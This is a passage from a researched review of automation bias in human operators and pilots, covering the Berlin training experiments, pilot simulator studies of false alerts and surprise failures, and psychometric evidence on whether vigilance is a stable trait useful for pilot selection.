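Over the two hours, the exposed students checked more thoroughly, opening 97.4% of the necessary readings compared with 92.0% for the others. This gap showed no sign of closing as trust returned. Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that a failure has a more lasting effect on behaviour than on trust. If so, asking trainees how much they trust an aid is a poor way to tell whether their training has worn off.

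The error counts are weaker evidence that the protection lasted. In the half-hour groups, which received five correct diagnoses first, none of the exposed students followed the final false diagnosis, compared with six of the unexposed students. In the two-hour groups, which received twenty, two exposed and three unexposed students followed it. The smaller gap doesn't prove that the protection faded, because most of the change came from unexposed students making fewer errors after the longer run, and numbers this small can vary by chance. But the evidence that the protection lasted even two hours consists of clicks, and a student can click on a reading without taking it in.

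Two hours is very short compared with a pilot's career, and Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects develop over months and years in real workplaces. A later experiment left a week between training and a three-hour test. Participants had trained with an aid that missed faults, one that misdiagnosed them, or a reliable one. Those who had trained with missed faults were very prone to automation bias when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, as one would expect if exposure protects only against the type of failure experienced. The groups started the test with different levels of trust in the aid, but these differences disappeared during the test.

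### Lost trust in correct advice

A staged failure could also do harm if it makes trainees distrust an aid that is nearly always right. The International Communication Association's *Humans less likely to return to an automated advisor* (2016) describes an experiment in which Andrew Prahl and Lyn Van Swol asked people to forecast hospital operating room scheduling, a task new to them. After receiving bad advice, participants were less likely to return to an automated advisor than to a human one.

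The Berlin group found nothing comparable in AutoCAMS, but did not look for it closely. Reichenbach and colleagues do not report how often students rejected correct diagnoses. They do report that the exposed students were not detectably slower than the others to accept or reject a diagnosis, so the extra verification seems to have added little time.

The difference between the two tasks probably matters more than the difference in their results. Someone who doubts a forecast cannot check it before the day arrives, so they can act on the doubt only by ignoring the advice. An AutoCAMS operator who doubts a diagnosis can usually check it by opening two to four readings, then accept it if it was right. Exposing trainees to failures is therefore safest when they have an independent check and know how to use it. Without one, a dramatic failure in training may teach them to discard good advice.

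Experiencing automation failures may also make trainees worse at their other tasks. Students who had experienced missed alarms opened about a third more readings while the aid reported no fault, which may have left them less attention for the two side tasks. Bahner and colleagues give no results for those tasks, so it isn't known whether the students recorded fewer readings on time or reacted more slowly to the symbol. A pilot who watches one display more closely might likewise neglect another.

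The rate of failures in training could also matter. The aid missed one fault in five during the 2008 training, a far higher miss rate than that of any cockpit alarm. Trainees need to learn that an aid can fail without coming to expect frequent failures, but an instructor with only an hour in the simulator can't stage failures at a realistic rate. Telling trainees the true rate alongside the staged failure might help, but the Berlin experiments did not test this.

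### The attention model and its verdict on training

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias. That seems hard to reconcile with these results, and it is more puzzling because Manzey worked on all the Berlin experiments. The conclusion makes more sense given the model he and Parasuraman proposed.

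Earlier researchers had usually treated complacency as a monitoring problem and automation bias as a decision-making problem. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that both depend largely on where people direct their attention. When an operator has several tasks, the manual ones suffer visibly if neglected, but an automated one usually carries on well, so attention drifts towards the manual ones. The operator may then stop looking at the instruments or, as in Berlin, keep looking without taking much in. How inattentive the operator becomes depends on the person, the situation and the automation.

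Manzey and colleagues describe two feedback loops that could drive such a process. In the first, correct advice increases trust, so the operator checks less. Because the aid is usually right, checking less has no bad consequences, and this encourages the operator to check even less. Other researchers have called this learned carelessness. In the second, a failure reduces trust, so the operator checks more.

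The experiments support the second loop much better than the first. Correct advice increased trust, but it did not make students skip the checks that mattered. In the first experiment of the 2012 paper, students gradually opened fewer readings, but they dropped only those that were useful but not essential. They opened about 93% of the necessary readings throughout. In 2010, the share of necessary readings that students opened did not fall significantly over two hours, and students who had seen twenty correct diagnoses made no more errors than those who had seen five. Carelessness may take longer than an afternoon to develop. Or students may keep opening the readings but pay less attention to them. The 2012 results make this quite plausible, although students who later made the error had not been spending less time on each reading.

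Effort seems to matter more than the passage of time. When two readings were enough to verify a diagnosis, students opened 97.6% of the readings they needed. For the hardest faults, which also required them to adjust the system and watch the response, they completed 91.1% of the verification steps. Most students with the most automated aid opened the readings but tended to skip the adjustments. A shorter check might therefore provide some of the benefit expected from training.

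The review also reports that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. The model explains why, since practice with an aid that works gives trainees more reasons not to check it. But the 80% and 18.2% omission rates in 2008 are strong evidence that practice with an aid that fails is more useful. Manzey and colleagues drew the same conclusion in 2012 and, citing the review, recommended considering practical experience of failures when designing training.

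Exposure to automation failures did not prevent every error. In the 2008 experiment, two of the eleven exposed students overlooked each fault that the automation missed, and in the 2010 experiment, two of the 44 followed a false diagnosis after already experiencing one. The review is therefore right that training does not eliminate automation bias, but a training department that skipped it for that reason would lose a substantial benefit, at least for the failures it can stage and for the first hour or two afterwards.

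## Simulator studies with professional pilots

Airline pilots have good reason to do better than the students in these experiments. They have years of training, they know what an engine fire should look like on the instruments, and a mistake could end their careers. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested how professional pilots responded to faulty automation. The participants flew "glass-cockpit" airliners, in which computer screens replace most of the old dials. The study used a part-task simulator, which reproduces only some of a pilot's work, and included opportunities for both omission and commission errors.

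### The false engine fire

Aviation Today reports that pilots in the study made simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400, including the engine indication and crew alerting system (EICAS), which announces faults. While the pilots were preparing, the researchers reminded them that an engine fire has five indicators besides EICAS. EICAS then announced a fire that did not exist, and virtually all the pilots shut down an engine.

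That looks worse than the students, who followed about two in three false directives, but the tasks are too different to compare. A student only had to decide whether to press a button, while a pilot who sees a fire message has to weigh the danger of ignoring a real fire against the loss of one of a 747-400's four engines. Shutting the engine down could be a sensible precaution. But in a questionnaire after the flight, the pilots said that an EICAS message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

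A lecture telling these pilots to look for other signs of fire would therefore have taught them little. They knew the rule, and the researchers had just reminded them of the signs. (The questionnaire may have made some of them think the question through for the first time, so their answers don't prove what they had in mind during the flight.)

Another explanation in the magazine is that the pilots may have doubted themselves. A pilot who hasn't been following events closely may assume that he has missed something rather than that the computer is wrong. A warning about unreliable computers would help this pilot little, since he needs a quick way to catch up with the state of the aircraft.

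The pilots also remembered signs of fire that had never appeared. Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu (2012), in *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), call this "phantom memory" and treat it as a case of people seeing what they expect to see. If they are right, phantom memory may explain why the pilots broke their own rule. A pilot who believed he had seen a second sign of fire would have thought he was following the rule.

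The false memory could also have formed later, as with the Berlin students who misreported a nitrogen flow. A pilot might have acted on the message alone and then, when asked about it, filled in the evidence a careful pilot would have had. A questionnaire can't separate these two possibilities.

Phantom memory is a problem for training whichever explanation is right. A pilot who falsely remembers a confirming sign may leave the simulator believing that the shutdown was correct, and learn nothing from the staged failure. An instructor who only asks what the pilot saw could reinforce the mistake. Replaying the displays would be safer, because it would show the pilot that the other indicators were normal.

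### Experience as a possible risk

In the 1998 study, more experienced pilots were more prone to automation bias. In their FAA report, Mosier and her colleagues also cite a 1994 study by Riley, in which experienced pilots were more likely than students to keep relying inappropriately on automation after it failed.

One possible reason is that experienced pilots have seen thousands of correct messages and very few false ones. This would be learned carelessness developing over years instead of hours. The FAA report suggests another reason, that experts are good at recognising familiar patterns. This skill helps a pilot judge from the view outside when to start a descent, but is much less useful with electronic data, where one misplaced digit can change the meaning of everything else and the pilot has to read each value.

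Neither explanation has much direct support. Experienced pilots are also older, and may have learned to fly under different training methods, so the correlation doesn't show that experience itself causes the bias. But it does count against the hope that pilots will become less prone to automation bias as they gain experience. It also makes flight hours a poor measure for airlines that want to select pilots who will resist the bias.

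Experienced pilots may also misunderstand the automation. The FAA report describes work by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) on the display that shows which mode the autopilot is in. Pilots often looked at this display and still failed to notice that the mode was wrong, because they misunderstood how the system worked. Unlike the Berlin students, who probably knew what their readings should have been, a pilot who doesn't know which mode to expect can look at the right display without recognizing the error.

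Teaching how the automation works could fix that. In a 2003 study by Casner, students at a professional pilot academy received 18 hours of classroom instruction on the principles of cockpit automation, then averaged between 82% and 91% on a written exam and a check flight in a full simulator. These scores show that the students had learned the material, but not that they would have caught an automation error. The students also took the tests as soon as the training finished, so the scores don't show how much they would remember later.

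### Making pilots feel accountable

The 1998 study also tested whether accountability would make pilots check more, that is, whether they would do so if they expected to have to justify their decisions. The researchers told one group that they would monitor and evaluate the pilots' use of the automation and interview the pilots afterwards about their performance and strategies. They told the other group that a computer breakdown prevented them from collecting performance data. To make this convincing, they switched off the monitors at the observation desk and pointed the video camera away from the pilots.

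This had no significant effect on performance. Students had responded better in a similar experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000). Those who were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance were more vigilant and made fewer errors of both kinds, and they took no longer to respond.

The pilots may have shown no reaction because they already felt accountable. Students in a laboratory start with almost no responsibility, so an experimenter can easily add some. Pilots have spent their careers answering for each flight, and a camera pointing at the wall is unlikely to undo that. The two groups of pilots may therefore have felt about equally accountable, so the experiment may provide little evidence about the effect of a real change in accountability.

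The researchers did find that pilots who reported a stronger internal sense of accountability in the debriefing questionnaire were significantly more likely to double-check the automation against other cues and made fewer omission errors. This doesn't establish that airlines should train pilots to feel accountable.

The pilots answered after the flight, so those who had checked carefully could have inferred from their own behaviour that they felt accountable. Another trait, such as general conscientiousness, could also have produced both the feeling and the checking. Random assignment rules out such explanations, and when the researchers assigned accountability at random, it made no significant difference. The reported benefit also concerned omission errors, so it gives no reason to think that feeling more accountable would have stopped pilots from obeying the fire message.

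Even if feeling accountable does cause the checking, a course may not be able to change that feeling. It might be a lasting trait, which would make the finding more useful for selection than for training, but it might equally have been a state that lasted for one afternoon. An airline could not simply ask applicants about it, since anyone who wants the job will say they feel accountable.

In their FAA report, Mosier and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that accountability works with professionals only if they internalise it, and that airlines should build a culture that supports this. They also say pilots need to know which indicators to check and where to find them. The recommendation about indicators has better support, because a pilot who wants to verify a message still has to know how. An airline that tries to build the culture still has to find a way to make pilots feel accountable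 from outside, which was a problem in the 1998 experiment too.

### Crews, checklists and warnings

Airlines teach an airliner's two pilots to catch each other's mistakes, but an earlier study found that a crew's equipment still made a large difference. In that study, which Aviation Today mentions briefly, 25% of the crews with traditional paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of the crews whose equipment automatically sensed the state of the aircraft. The magazine doesn't say whether the shutdown was a mistake, but Parasuraman and Manzey say in their 2010 review that the crews shut down the wrong engine.

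The magazine also omits the number of crews. The percentages would fit groups as small as four, and a result of three crews against one could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real, one likely reason is that a paper checklist makes the crew look up the state of each system themselves. Automatic sensing removes that step, and with it the chance to notice that something doesn't fit. The equipment might then make a crew check more without changing what the pilots believe about automation.

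In 2001, Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell published a study of automation bias in professional aircrews, the counterpart to Skitka's briefing experiment with students. There is no good evidence that warnings help professionals. According to the 2010 review, training and instructions do not cure automation bias, which affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals.

Mosier's later advice also suggests that the crew study found no benefit from warnings. Her 2012 report with Fischer and Orasanu cites the study as a further example of phantom memory, but its discussion of how to counter automation bias doesn't mention any warning that had worked on pilots. That would be a strange omission if Mosier's own study had found one. Instead, the report cites general research into judgement and says that merely warning people about a bias is not enough to eradicate it. This doesn't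 prove that warnings are useless. A warning might slightly reduce professionals' errors, and only a large study could detect that.

The FAA report describes an experiment by Lehner and colleagues (2008) on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, in a complex intelligence analysis task. Participants listed competing hypotheses and the evidence for them in a matrix. The method reduced the bias, but only in people with no experience of intelligence analysis. Professionals may already have their own ways of working, which a short instruction doesn't displace. One experiment in a different field can't establish that the same is true of pilots, but it is a good reason not to assume that methods that work on students will work on airline pilots.

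### Rehearsed emergencies and surprises

If telling pilots about failures has little effect, practising for them might help more. Pilots already practise emergencies in airline simulators, but they usually know what is coming. Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams studied whether this practice prepares crews for real emergencies. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release about their study, cites several fatal crashes in which pilots failed to apply skills they had learned in training.

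*Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (Landman and five colleagues, 2018) cites Casner's study as evidence that predictable practice produces "brittle" skills, which transfer well to a test that resembles the training but may fail in a new and unexpected emergency. Casner's study assessed how well pilots' existing training had prepared them to handle abnormal events, so it isn't direct evidence about detecting automation errors or about the effect of a new course. Still, it suggests a risk in staging automation failures predictably. If the fire message is always false in the second hour of a session, pilots may learn to distrust it only during that hour.

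Landman's team tested an alternative with 20 airline pilots, who flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers. All of them practised the same three problems over 14 short runs: an engine failure during take-off, an engine failure in flight, and a rudder failure. Ten pilots knew which failure was coming and how to respond, and they repeated each type of run several times before moving on. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong. For them, the researchers mixed the types of failure, varied details such as which engine failed and the wind direction, and explained each failure only after the pilots had tried to deal with it once.

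The practice involved about half an hour of flying. In the same session, the pilots then flew from an unfamiliar runway, and the right engine gradually lost most of its power during take-off. Later in the flight, the rudder also lost most of its effect.

| Result in the surprise flight | Unpredictable practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Mean throttle on the good engine as speed fell to 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
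| Mean time to name the engine failure | 22.0 seconds | 20.5 seconds |
| Mean time to name the rudder failure | 10.9 seconds | 24.1 seconds |

The difference in landings is very large and unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 20 pilots (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ .005). Of the pilots whose practice had been predictable, four lost control in the air and another four came down off the runway.

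The throttle settings help explain why. When one engine is weak, power from the other makes the aircraft turn and roll towards the weak side. Below about 80 knots, the control surfaces can no longer counteract this. A pilot who feels the aircraft rolling may instinctively add power, which makes the roll worse, and three pilots in the predictable group did this. It is safer to land fast, or to descend steeply with little power. Neither group had practised that landing, so the pilots had to work it out from the principle behind the earlier runs. The pilots whose practice had been unpredictable also rated the events as easier to understand.

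However, the pilots who had variable practice were not detectably faster at noticing the failures. The two groups took almost the same time to name the engine failure. The difference was larger for the rudder failure but not statistically significant, and it is based only on the pilots who named the fault correctly, five in one group and seven in the other. The experiment therefore shows that variable practice helped pilots handle a failure, but not that it helped them detect one.

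Another part of the experiment is more relevant to automation bias. Before the main test, the pilots flew a circuit with a faulty airspeed indicator. From lift-off, its reading fell one knot further below the true speed every second. Pilots could discover the fault by comparing the reading with the aircraft's pitch, vertical speed, ground speed and response to the controls.

Nearly all the pilots identified the problem, but slowly. Those who succeeded took an average of 118 seconds after unpredictable practice and 136 seconds after predictable practice. By then, if the error kept growing at the same rate, the indicator was reading more than 100 knots too low, when the aircraft was supposed to fly the circuit at 130 knots. Some pilots may have realised earlier that something was wrong, since timing stopped only when they named the faulty instrument. But they had just flown 14 runs with malfunctions,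 so they were probably more suspicious than a pilot on an ordinary flight.

The 18-second difference between the groups was not significant. With nine usable times in each group, the practice could plausibly have made pilots anywhere from about 15 seconds slower to about 50 seconds faster. Landman's team did not expect a difference, because the practice had not involved a false instrument. They included this flight to check that one group wasn't simply better at dealing with surprises. The result is compatible with the narrow protection that failure exposure gave the Berlin students.

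Landman's team acknowledge that the practice was brief and that they did not measure long-term effects. The pilots took the test minutes after the training, whereas an airline needs the benefit to last for months. The obvious next step would be to combine the two lines of research by exposing pilots to false and missing alerts at unpredictable moments, then testing them much later with an automation failure they haven't practised. Mosier and colleagues already recommend training with automation failures in their FAA report, but they rely partly on the Berlin group's work with students. They also warn that there is no "magic bullet" for keeping pilots vigilant over many hours of flying.

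### Teaching pilots how to monitor

In *Monitoring for Flight Path Management*, a set of slides for the training council of a pilots' association, Feary, Mumaw and Billman (2020) of NASA's Ames Research Center argue that good monitoring is neither vigilance nor effort. Pilots normally look around for the information they need to make sense of the situation, rather than fixing their attention on one source. They also face interruptions, high workload, fatigue and wandering thoughts, so nobody can keep full track of the flight path throughout a working day.

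This is expert analysis, not an experimental result, but it challenges both proposals from 2000. If lapses are inevitable, telling pilots to pay more attention will achieve little, because they can't do so for long. If monitoring mainly means knowing what to look for, an airline that selects people for how well they can stare at one gauge may be selecting for the wrong ability.

The Ames group's alternative is anticipatory monitoring. Billman's (2025) tutorial on it teaches pilots to predict what the aircraft will do next and then check whether it does. The tutorial demonstrates strategies for judging whether the aircraft is keeping to its path and whether it may have trouble managing its energy (its combination of speed and height). It also covers what the two pilots should say to each other so that they understand the situation in the same way.

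Anticipating what the aircraft should do next could help pilots avoid omission errors, because the expectation can prompt them to check a display when no alert does. A pilot who expects the aircraft to level off at 10,000 feet in two minutes knows which display to check and when, and can notice if the aircraft keeps climbing. This is less useful for faults such as a slow leak, because the flight plan doesn't indicate when to check for them.

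The phantom memories in the 1998 study suggest a risk in teaching anticipatory monitoring. Those pilots may have believed they saw signs of fire because they expected to see them. A strong expectation can help people know where to look, but it can also lead them to see what they expect. A course would have to teach pilots to look for evidence that their expectation is wrong, and an instructor would have to check that they had read the display and not just glanced at it.

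*Cognitive Engineering in Training*, which describes a related learning environment for monitoring the flight path, identifies skills and knowledge that pilots pick up from experience but not from training, and suggests that less experienced pilots probably lack them. This seems to conflict with the finding that experienced pilots were more prone to automation bias, but both could be true. Years of flying may teach pilots where to look while also giving them less and less reason to do so. Training could then aim to give new pilots this knowledge before they come to trust the automation.

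It is still hard to find out whether such courses work, because nothing goes wrong on most flights, and good and bad monitoring then produce the same result. The Ames group has published a review, *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020), and a separate guide of almost 70 pages, *Methods for evaluating the effectiveness of programs to train pilot monitoring* (Billman, Mumaw and Feary, 2020). Exam scores and pilots' opinions of a course are easy to collect, but they don't show whether the pilots would notice a missing alert. Eye-tracking comes closer, though pilots can look straight at a wrong autopilot mode without realising that it is wrong. The most convincing measure would be whether pilots catch an unexpected automation failure weeks or months after the course.

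## Psychometric studies of vigilance as a lasting personal trait

Training protects pilots only partly, and nobody yet knows for how long, so an airline might prefer to hire people who are already vigilant, as Skitka's second proposal implies. Psychologists were looking for lasting differences in vigilance between people, and a test to measure them, long before 2000. The early results were poor, and a 1982 review by Davies and Parasuraman, quoted in *Task Engagement and Attentional Resources* (Matthews, Warm and Smith, 2017), called the practical implications of this research "disappointing".

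### How researchers measure vigilance

In a vigilance test, a person watches a long series of similar events and presses a key when one of them is a signal. Ideally the signals are rare and the watch is long, but few employers could give every applicant a two-hour test. Researchers have therefore designed versions lasting about ten minutes, in which each event is so brief or so blurred that performance starts to fall within minutes.

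The hit rate, the percentage of signals a person catches, is misleading by itself, since someone who pressed the key at every event would catch them all. Researchers therefore also count false alarms, which are key presses when there was no signal. Signal detection theory uses the two figures to separate a person's sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from other events, from their willingness to respond. Its measure of sensitivity is called d-prime:

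d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1, 16% into about −1 and 2.3% into about −2. Three imaginary observers illustrate the formula.

| Observer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 16% | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| B | 50% | 2.3% | 0 − (−2) = 2 |
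| C | 84% | 2.3% | 1 − (−2) = 3 |

A catches far more signals than B, but only because A presses the key more readily. An instructor could probably raise B's hit rate by telling B to report anything doubtful, but B would then give more false alarms. That instruction would not give either of them C's ability to tell signals apart, which a selector would be looking for.

d′ is hard to measure in people who make almost no false alarms, and Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that common vigilance tasks produce very few. Suppose a 12-minute test shows one event a second, and a quarter of the events are signals. Someone who wrongly presses the key for five of the 540 non-signals, instead of one, has a d′ about 0.55 lower, which is more than half the gap between A and C. Many researchers therefore use the hit rate instead, which doesn't show whether someone detects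 signals well or just presses the key readily.

### Overall level and decline over time

Two people can catch the same number of signals in an hour even if one performs steadily and the other starts well and then declines. This difference could matter on a long flight, and some traits may affect only the decline. Szalma (2009) describes an experiment by Helton and colleagues in which pessimists declined more steeply than optimists but did not differ significantly from them in overall performance.

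The decline is harder to measure than the overall level because it is a difference between two scores and contains the error in both. In one 12-minute test used below, scores in any two of the six periods correlated at about 0.69, judging by the test's published consistency figure. If each period's score had a reliability of 0.8, the difference between two periods would have a reliability of only about 0.35, so most of the apparent variation in people's decline would be measurement error.

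*An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* found that average performance fell during the watch, but between a third and two thirds of participants improved, depending on the measure. The type of task can matter more than the person. *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* reports that 24 of 25 people got worse over time on one version of a computer-security task, while 96% improved on another.

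People whose performance declines over time on one measure of attention also do not reliably decline on others. *Sustained attention in adult ADHD* examined correlations between declines on several attention measures in a combined group of healthy adults and patients with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Most correlations were not significant, and the largest was 0.38. In a much larger sample of nearly 600 people, *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* found that the decline in hits was only slightly related to the decline in executive control, the ability to manage one's own attention.

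One reason may be that people's vigilance declines in different ways. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* tested 99 young adults and found evidence that they became less willing to respond and less sensitive, and had lapses in which they missed the event altogether. Researchers still disagree about how much each contributes. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review, describes an argument that much of the decline is a change in willingness to respond, driven by motivation and effort. Measuring only the slope of the decline would mix these mechanisms together, so the overall level of vigilance is the better candidate for a lasting trait.

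### Whether people keep their rank on a second test

The simplest way to test whether a trait lasts is to measure the same people twice, some time apart, and correlate their scores. *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* collects such correlations from earlier studies. For the continuous performance test, a common attention test in which people respond to a target in a stream of symbols, the correlations for false responses range from 0.51 to 0.73. The only correlation listed for missed targets is 0.42. On another test, the correlation was 0.15 for hit rate and 0.85 for average response speed.

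*An Investigation of the Acute Effects of Oligofructose-Enriched Inulin*, a nutrition experiment that included a vigilance task, shows a similar contrast, with 0.5 for false alarms and 0.8 for simple reaction time. Response speed seems to be more repeatable than how often people miss targets. This is a problem for pilot selection, because missing a failure in a cockpit is far more like missing a target than pressing a key slowly.

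If scores follow a normal curve, a correlation of 0.42 between the two tests means that someone in the better half on the first has about a 64% chance of being in the better half again, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation may be low partly because most people miss only a few targets, so one or two extra misses can lower a person's rank a lot. If so, a longer test would help, but it would have to be five or six times as long to reach a reliability of 0.8. A longer test wouldn't help if the people themselves had changed between the two days.

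Developers of vigilance tests often report much better figures, but for the consistency of scores within a single session. Weldon and Shingledecker (2009), in *Vigilant Warrior™*, give values between 0.93 and 0.97 for consistency from one part of a session to another. Such values don't show that scores are stable over time, because an applicant who slept badly could do poorly for the whole hour and do well the next week.

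Matthews and colleagues (2017) found evidence of both lasting and temporary differences in vigilance. They gave 204 healthy people a 12-minute vigilance test and retested them several months later, when 96 had a cold. Statistical models fitted the results very poorly unless they allowed vigilance in the first test to influence vigilance in the second, so some of the difference between people had lasted for months. But people with colds detected fewer signals throughout the second test, although the two groups had performed alike when healthy.

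### Whether there is one general ability

People who select pilots also need to know whether someone who is vigilant on one task will be vigilant on another. In that paper's other experiment, 220 students completed two 12-minute tests in which pairs of flickering lines appeared on a screen. In the comparison test, the signal was a pair with one line longer than the other. In the memory test, the signal was a pair with both lines longer than usual, so students had to remember the usual length.

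Hit rates on the two tests correlated at 0.59, so they shared about 35% of their variance. This is a substantial link, but the tests used nearly identical displays and the students took both in one session, so some of it must come from things like eyesight and how alert each student was that day. Even so, a model with a single vigilance ability fitted the data poorly, and one with two related abilities fitted much better. Similarly, Parasuraman and Davies found in 1977 that tasks requiring the same kind of judgement correlated more highly than tasks that didn't.

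Scores on less similar tests correlate even more weakly. *Do Attentional Lapses Account for the Worst Performance Rule?* measured lapses of attention with questionnaires, performance and physiological recordings, and these measures correlated weakly or not at all. A general ability could still exist, and if each measure reflects it only weakly, researchers may find it by combining many of them.

*Building a construct-valid battery of performance and self-report indicators of sustained attention*, a 2025 study, combined several attention tasks with people's reports, made during the tasks, of whether their thoughts had wandered. The two kinds of measure had enough in common to suggest a shared ability to keep attention steady. But people who scored higher on it also tended to be more motivated to succeed and more interested in the tasks. It is therefore hard to tell from a low score whether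 an applicant lacks the ability or was just bored, and someone bored by flickering lines might find a cockpit interesting.

The timing of the signals also matters. In *Working Memory Capacity and Sustained Attention*, Unsworth and Robison used four experiments to compare people's slowest responses with their working memory capacity, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The slowest responses were related to capacity when the interval between events was long or varied, but not when it was short and fixed. Automation failures come at long and irregular intervals, so a test with short, fixed intervals might miss the differences that matter most to an airline.

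### Extraversion, conscientiousness and boredom

Skitka's proposal was about personality, and extraversion is the trait researchers have studied most. In the 1960s the psychologist Hans Eysenck proposed that extraverts and introverts differ in arousal, roughly how alert the brain is. His theory predicts that extraverts do worse on monotonous monitoring tasks. Harry Koelega's 1992 meta-analysis "mildly supported" this prediction, according to Smulders (2008).

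That average has been hard to reproduce reliably. In *Vigilance performance and extraversion reconsidered*, Schmidt, Beauducel and colleagues (2004) note that many studies found no difference between extraverts and introverts, including a 1997 experiment designed to follow Koelega's conclusions. Schmidt's team then searched earlier studies for a task that did produce a difference, and they report in their title that such differences "can indeed be induced". An effect that depends on choosing the right task is interesting for theory but of little use to an employer, whose task is already fixed.

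Small studies add little to this. *Exploring The Effects Of Extraversion On Social Facilitation And Vigilance Task Performance* found that extraverts caught a smaller proportion of signals in a 24-minute task, but it had only 39 participants. In a sample that size, a correlation must exceed about 0.32 to be statistically significant, so studies that find an effect tend to overestimate it.

Shaw, Matthews and colleagues (2010), in *Individual differences in vigilance*, measured the five broad traits of the Five Factor Model (conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism, openness and agreeableness) in 210 people who took a demanding 12-minute vigilance test. The traits were weak predictors of how many signals people caught, although a conscientious person might be expected to keep checking. In their summary, the researchers single out only extraversion, which correlated negatively with performance.

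A 1977 study by Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone, cited by Weldon and Shingledecker, suggested that people who bore easily may be worse at monitoring a simulated radar display. Weldon and Shingledecker included a boredom questionnaire in their own research, but it was little help. One of its scales contributed to a broader measure of how vivid and enjoyable people find their experiences, and that measure correlated with detections at only 0.09 on one version of the test and 0.05 on the other.

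These results show that a personality questionnaire is a poor substitute for measuring vigilance itself. Personality may still matter in flying, since a conscientious pilot may prepare better, follow checklists and turn up rested, none of which affects a 12-minute laboratory test.

### Ability, engagement and a simulated battlefield

Researchers predicted vigilance better when they combined several kinds of predictor. In 2009, Victor Finomore, Matthews and Warm reexamined the problem and reached much the same discouraging conclusion about individual differences as the 1982 review, except that general cognitive ability seemed to matter more.

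Shaw's experiment fits that view. Weldon and Shingledecker give detailed correlations for 210 people, almost certainly the same ones as in Shaw's experiment. Half took a comparison version of the test and half took a memory version.

| Correlation with signals detected | Comparison version | Memory version |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning test | 0.27* | 0.26* |
| Vocabulary test | 0.08 | 0.29* |
| Impulsivity | −0.17 | −0.13 |
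| Absent-mindedness and related traits | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| Engagement before the test | 0.36* | 0.12 |
| Engagement after the test | 0.46* | 0.40* |
| Coping by concentrating on the task | 0.28* | 0.40* |
| Coping by avoidance | −0.43* | −0.30* |

\* Statistically significant.

Task engagement is a state that combines energy, motivation and concentration. Its highest correlations, which make it look like the best predictor in the table, come from questionnaires that people filled in after the test, when knowing that they had missed signals could have influenced their answers. Engagement measured before the test avoids this problem, but it predicted performance on only one version of the test. In the 2017 studies by Matthews and colleagues, engagement beforehand had a small but real correlation of 0.20 to 0.22 with later detections.

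The team then tried to predict performance on a longer, more realistic task. In *Predicting battlefield vigilance*, Matthews, Warm and colleagues (2014) tested 462 people on a 60-minute military simulation. Participants watched vehicles move across a map while a tank with two gun barrels flashed up for a twentieth of a second every second. In one version, they had to report when the barrels differed in length. In three others, they had to report when both barrels were longer than normal; one of these gave hints about upcoming signals, and another added a listening task.

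Before the long watch, everyone took a 45-minute battery of personality questionnaires, ability tests, a 12-minute vigilance test and questions about their state. Personality was unrelated to d′ on the watch. Weldon and Shingledecker then added the other measures one at a time to see how much of the variation between people each explained.

| Share of variation explained | Comparing the barrels (110 people) | Remembering their length (352 people) |
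|---|---|---|
| Ability tests | 8.6% | 15.0% |
| 12-minute vigilance test, in addition | 19.8% | 12.0% |
| Engagement after the short test, in addition | 4.3% | 1.1% |
| Total | about 33% | about 28% |

The paper's text gives 27.1% for the second total, but its table adds up to 28.1%. Matthews and colleagues report that, across the four versions, the full battery predicted between 24% and 44% of the variation, compared with less than 10% for standard psychological tests. Explaining a third of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.57, which is very good for a test of this kind.

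The 33% is probably somewhat too high. The researchers chose engagement because it was the strongest of their state measures in these same data, which favours measures that did well by chance. The usual correction for the number of predictors lowers the figure to about 30%, even without allowing for that choice.

A more serious problem for selection is that people took the battery immediately before the long watch. The short vigilance test therefore measured them about an hour before the performance it predicted, in the same mood and on the same amount of sleep. An airline needs a score that still predicts performance years later. To find out how much of the result would last, the researchers would have had to give the battery and the long watch in different months.

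An earlier study from the same laboratory has the same limitation. For *Diagnostic Methods for Predicting Performance Impairment During a Sustained Attention Task*, Matthews, Warm and Washburn (2005) gave 187 students three two-minute tasks, then had them monitor a display resembling air traffic control for 40 minutes. Students who felt engaged during the short tasks, and who coped by concentrating on them, did better on the monitoring task. A personality questionnaire predicted so little that the researchers left it out of their discussion.

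Their stated aim was to assess whether soldiers were fit for duty, and the results suit that purpose better than hiring. A brief test before a shift could pick out someone who is too tired or ill to monitor well that day. The cold study also fits this use better, because the researchers could attribute the whole effect of a cold on vigilance to the accompanying loss of engagement. An airline cannot ensure that pilots stay engaged by choosing the right applicants if a cold can take that engagement away.

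Traits could still affect vigilance indirectly, through a person's state during the task. Shaw and colleagues found that personality was related to how people felt during the test, though it barely predicted how many signals they caught. But the indirect effect would be small. If a trait correlated at 0.3 with engagement, and engagement at 0.3 with vigilance, the trait would correlate with vigilance at only about 0.09 by this route.

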